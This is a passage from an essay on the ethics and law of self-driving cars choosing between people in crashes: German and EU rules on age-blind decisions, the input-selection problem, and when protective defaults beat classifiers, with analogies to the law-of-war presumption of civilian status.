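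The report then declines to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It adds that saving as many people as possible might be reasonable when several lives are already in immediate danger, but the members could not agree on this and asked for more research. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, reasonably finds these passages confusing. If a car can't stop and has five people ahead and one to the side, whether it may swerve seems to depend on whether the person to the side was already in danger, and the report doesn't explain how to decide that.

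The condition about equal risk is also hard to meet. At the average miss rates in the audit by Li and colleagues, a car that brakes for everyone it detects in a single image would brake for 76% of adults and 56% of children. The braking makes everyone safer, but it helps adults more than children.

### How German law and European guidance treated the rule

Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act adopted only part of Rule 9. In Kirchmair's translation, the act requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If human life will be harmed whichever way the car goes, the system must not weight people further "on the basis of personal characteristics". The act contains no general ban on offsetting victims and no duty to save the greater number. A 2022 decree adds that a car must not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting other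 people.

Kirchmair objects that these provisions leave manufacturers a lot of freedom, and argues that a law addressed to software has to contain numbers. Compliance is also hard to check. Under the road traffic act (2024 text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry), the manufacturer itself declares that the car meets the requirements. The car's keeper must store data such as speed, position and weather for accidents and near misses. The required data don't expressly include how the software classified the people nearby, so an investigator who had nothing else might be unable to tell whether someone's age had affected the car's choice.

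An expert group appointed by the European Commission said in September 2020 that a car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed sound principles of risk throughout the events leading up to the dilemma and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented it. The group did not prescribe an outcome for each dilemma.

However, the group would allow cars to treat road users differently before any crash. If cyclists suffer more harm than their time on the road would explain, cars could slow down near them and leave them more space. Cars could do the same for young children, whose movements are harder to predict, and for wheelchair users. The group would require evidence that cars can detect these people accurately and reliably, and the extra protection must not raise the total harm to any other group of road users above its present level.

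The two documents are compatible because Rule 9 applies only once an accident is unavoidable. A rule to spare the younger person would break it, but wider braking margins for children, like those in the prototype of Pu and colleagues, would not. Those margins might still fail the European group's test of reliable detection, because the detectors in Li's audit missed many children.

### The case for ignoring traits

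Supporters of rules that ignore personal traits argue that everyone has an equal claim not to be killed. On this view, a child's claim is no stronger than a pensioner's, even though the child may lose more years of life. The German report derives this from the constitutional protection of human dignity and calls the individual "sacrosanct". People who accept this premise would reject age-based choices even if software could determine everyone's age accurately.

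Privacy is a separate argument for ignoring personal traits. Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, imagines a car whose moral rule depends on whether someone is a grandmother. A camera can estimate whether a person is female and old, but some grandmothers are young and some old women have no grandchildren. Facial recognition linked to a suitable database could identify grandmothers, but it would make every car part of a mass surveillance network. Pedestrians would be watched without benefiting from the service, and they couldn't properly opt out.

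A rule that ignores personal traits also needs one fewer classifier, so a mistaken age label can't make it favour the wrong person. A planner like that of Geisslinger and colleagues can compare risks without identifying which people are children.

### The case for using them

The main objection is that age affects how badly a collision hurts someone and how a person is likely to move. Suppose, using invented figures, that a collision at a certain speed seriously injures 20% of adults and 30% of children. If 3% of pedestrians are children, an age-blind estimate of an unknown pedestrian's risk of serious injury in that collision is 20.3%. Now suppose a car must choose between a 10% chance of hitting a child on the left and a 12% chance of hitting an adult on the right.

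| | Child on the left | Adult on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 10% | 12% |
| Risk of serious injury, ignoring age | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Risk of serious injury, using age | 3.0% | 2.4% |

The age-blind car steers left because the risk looks lower there, although it is higher. A car that used age would steer right. It would use age only as evidence of how likely an injury is, without valuing the child's life more than the adult's.

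A person who believes in equal status could accept this use of age and still reject "spare the younger person". Rule 9 seems to forbid both, since it bars any distinction based on age or physical constitution. The 2021 act is less clear, because an estimate of injury risk is arguably not a "weighting" of people. A regulator could reasonably allow the estimate, but would then have to check that a manufacturer hadn't used it to introduce a preference for the young.

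Unpredictable movement is easier to handle without classifying pedestrians by age. A car can leave more room for anyone who is running, changing direction or standing beside a ball. It can also give every pedestrian the margin suitable for a child. This protects children the software mistakes for adults, but makes journeys slower.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling has defended a method that would make room for any trait that matters morally. According to Lundgren, Keeling argued in 2020 that we should first settle what is valuable in simplified cases where the facts are certain, and then choose the action with the highest expected value. If age matters in the simplified case, a 60% chance that someone is a child should count for something too. (Lundgren notes that Keeling seems to have taken a different view in a later doctoral thesis.)

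Lundgren replies that the amount of uncertainty we should accept is itself a moral question. How fast a car may drive, for example, depends partly on how reliably it can tell a pedestrian from a tree. Lundgren also points out that a machine may lack a relevant fact or have a false one. Missing facts are the bigger problem for Keeling's method, because a calculation of expected value leaves out anyone the car hasn't detected.

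### Which facts a machine should have

Lundgren calls the choice of facts the input-selection problem, and illustrates it with a machine that applies a perfect moral theory to incomplete information. Suppose a car ought to spare a grandmother rather than a child, but a child rather than any other adult. A car that can't distinguish grandmothers from other adults will spare the child even when the adult is a grandmother. That decision is wrong, although it is right given the information the car has. A better moral theory wouldn't help, because the car already has the right one.

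More facts can fix such errors, but using them has drawbacks besides the loss of privacy. Sensors and processing cost money. Extra inputs usually make a model more complex, so it is harder to explain a decision or trace what went wrong. Even data that looks harmless can reveal private information about people. Lundgren cites research that predicted people's politics and sexuality from their Facebook likes.

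Extra inputs also take time to process. Suppose that estimating ages delays braking by 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 2.8 metres before it brakes. If braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped it just short of a pedestrian, it now hits them at about 24 km/h. A car could avoid this delay by braking as soon as it detects a person and estimating their age afterwards. But when it has to choose a direction immediately, a simpler rule may produce a better result than one that distinguishes more finely between people but finishes too late.

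Lundgren recommends that designers begin with the goal of the decision, list the technical ways to achieve it, and identify how much privacy, transparency and time each would sacrifice. They should then ask how much certainty is worth those sacrifices, including whether it matters morally if the car is 80% or 99% sure that someone has a certain trait. The procedure doesn't settle these questions, because it includes no method for weighing the privacy of millions of pedestrians against a small number of injuries. It does require anyone who argues for using a trait to explain how the car would detect it.

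The procedure could give different answers about using age in different decisions. A car may need only a rough estimate of height to set a braking margin, and it can delete that estimate within seconds. Choosing a victim by age would require far more certainty, and probably far more intrusive data, for a situation that hardly ever arises.

### Unequal detection under equal rules

A rule that ignores personal traits still treats people unequally if the detector misses some groups more often than others. At the average miss rates in Li's audit, a rule that only counts people in effect gives a child 0.74 times the weight of an adult, whereas respondents to the Moral Machine survey preferred to spare the young.

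Testers therefore need age labels even if the car doesn't use them. A manufacturer that didn't record age in its test data could not discover that its detector missed children more often than adults. Rule 9 doesn't prohibit such records, since it governs what a car does in an unavoidable accident. A regulator could forbid age-based choices on the road and still require separate miss rates for children and adults before approving the car.

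### Presumptions of civilian status

The law of war has the best-developed rules for protecting people and objects in cases of doubt. Two of them are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts. Article 50(1) requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52(3) covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using one of them to contribute effectively to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

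Courts also apply the first presumption. Case Matrix Network, a legal resource on international crimes, quotes a court chamber that restates it and adds that the presence of some non-civilians doesn't change the character of a predominantly civilian population.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, and for years its military held that the presumptions were not part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The 2015 US Law of War Manual quoted both articles but asserted that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" in customary law, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute. The December 2016 edition kept that position and the 2023 revision reversed it, according to another of the institute's commentaries.

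Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Department of Defense described the change as clarifying requirements critical to protecting civilians. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify a target.

Critics disagree about how much the new wording achieves. A Lieber Institute commentary objects that the presumption sets no level of information that would overturn it. It argues that the presumption of innocence would be of little use to a jury that wasn't told what it takes to prove guilt. In place of such a threshold, the manual requires commanders to act in good faith. Another Lieber Institute commentary defends a flexible standard, arguing that states have long attacked some targets despite some doubt.

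The effect of a presumption in a manual also depends on whether the institution takes it seriously. Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, report that the United States sent no delegation when a group it had co-founded to discuss protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in September. The presumption still stands, but the absence suggests that commanders may not apply it firmly.

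### When a default beats a classifier

A protective default is worth having when the expected loss from wrongly leaving people unprotected exceeds the expected loss from protecting others needlessly. To compare it with a classifier, let *p* be the share of people who should have protection, such as the share of children among pedestrians. Let *L* be the loss from leaving one of them unprotected, and *N* the loss from protecting someone who doesn't need it. The classifier recognises a share *s* of the children and misclassifies a share *f* of the adults as children.

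A default that protects everybody never leaves a child unprotected, so its only cost is needless protection. The classifier makes both kinds of mistake. Their average costs per person are

default: (1 − *p*) × *N*

classifier: *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *N*

The default is cheaper when

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *N*

The left side is the probability that the classifier leaves a child unprotected, multiplied by the harm of doing so. The right side is the probability that the default needlessly protects someone the classifier would have recognised as an adult, multiplied by the harm of that. The table uses invented figures to show how large *L* must be relative to *N* for the default to be the better rule.

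| People to whom the default applies | Share who are children | *s* | *f* | Default is better if *L*/*N* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone outside a school | 50% | 80% | 10% | 4.5 |
| Figures of doubtful age | 30% | 80% | 10% | 10.5 |
| Figures of doubtful age, at night | 30% | 60% | 30% | 4.1 |
| All pedestrians | 3% | 80% | 10% | 146 |

If failing to give a child extra room is 50 times as bad as giving an adult extra room, the default is better in the first three rows and the classifier is better in the last. A carmaker should therefore apply the default where children are common or the classifier is poor, but not necessarily elsewhere.

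Protecting everyone by default is the same as setting the classifier's threshold at zero. A designer who knew how bad each kind of error was could choose a better threshold, and with that threshold and accurate probabilities, the classifier would never do worse than the default. If *L* is 50 times *N*, the car should protect anyone with at least about a 2% chance of being a child. The default gives better results only when the software uses the wrong threshold or its probabilities are unreliable, for instance at night. It is also easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a car gives everyone outside a school extra room without examining its probabilities.

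The same arithmetic can give legal "doubt" a number. Suppose a commander may attack when 90% sure that a person is a fighter. The highest acceptable chance of killing a civilian is then 10%, which implies that killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter. If the standard is "more likely than not", the implied ratio is one to one, and the presumption of civilian status gives civilians hardly any extra protection. Lawyers may prefer to leave the number open so that commanders can use judgement, but someone has to choose a threshold for a weapon system that acts on a classifier's output.

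### Confident mistakes

A default for doubtful cases doesn't apply when the system is confidently wrong. Suppose a car treats a person as a child unless its software is at least 90% sure that the person is an adult. If the software mistakes 20 of 100 children for adults, and is at least 90% sure about 8 of them, the default protects only the other 12. An overconfident model, such as the one Ferdous tested on darkened images, could leave a much larger share of the misclassified children unprotected.

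Article 52(3) mentions schools, but it could have protected the school in Minab only if someone had doubted its entry in the target database. Similarly, ChatGPT's safer default for users of uncertain age does not protect a 13-year-old whom the software classifies as an adult with high confidence.

Designers can reduce this problem by making the default depend on circumstances instead of the system's confidence. A car could give everyone extra room in the dark or outside a school. The American rule on stopping for school buses works this way, and expiry dates for target entries would too. Such a default will protect people needlessly more often than one based on confidence, but it still works when the system is wrongly confident.

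### Pretending to be protected

People who don't deserve protection can take advantage of a rule that protects everyone in doubt. The US military gave this as one reason for rejecting a rule that people must be presumed civilians when their status is unclear. In its earlier manual, quoted by the Lieber Institute, it wrote that fighters without lawful status "may seek to take advantage of a legal presumption of civilian status". It was also concerned that the rule would encourage defenders not to keep military targets away from civilians, which would put civilians in more danger.

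A default can still be worth keeping when some fighters exploit it. Suppose killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, and 50 civilians and 50 fighters are among the people whose status is in doubt. If more fighters disguise themselves, the default remains the better policy until the number of fighters in doubt reaches 450. By then the harm from sparing fighters has risen ninefold, and *N* may rise too if disguised fighters can attack from among the people they are hiding behind. The manual was right that this harm is real. But fighters gain by posing as civilians whenever their enemy spares people who look like civilians, so abolishing the formal presumption wouldn't remove the incentive.

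The temptation to cheat depends on what the protection gives people. An adult has little reason to pose as a teenager to get a more restricted chatbot, but an adult who wants to contact children has a strong reason to pose as a child if the default gives access to a children's chat room. Pedestrians who know that a car will always stop for them may step out whenever they like, which would slow traffic and could cause rear-end collisions. A designer can therefore apply defaults generously when they only restrict the protected person, but should add a further check before a default grants access to other vulnerable people.

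### Protected people on both sides

A default that protects people in doubt gives no answer when protecting one person endangers another who also qualifies. Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two people, and there is a 60% chance that the person on the left is a child and a 15% chance that the person on the right is. If the default treats anyone with at least a 10% chance of being a child as a child, it can't determine whom to protect, because it ignores the difference between 60% and 15%. Worst-case rules can also give no answer when the worst outcome is equally bad on both sides.

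Switching back to the probabilities would settle the choice but also bring back the age-based comparison that Rule 9 forbids. A tie-breaker that ignores personal traits, such as braking hard in the lane or taking the path with the lower collision risk, avoids that comparison. In war, a separate rule forbids attacks on military targets that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The presumption determines only who counts as a civilian when the two are compared.

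A default of protecting people in doubt can be most dangerous when only one side appears to have anyone on it. If the car detects what may be a person on the left and nobody on the right, it will steer right and may hit someone it has missed. Using the default only to slow down or widen a safety margin avoids most of this danger. Before using it to steer, the car needs positive evidence that the other side is clear, such as an estimated probability that the space is empty.
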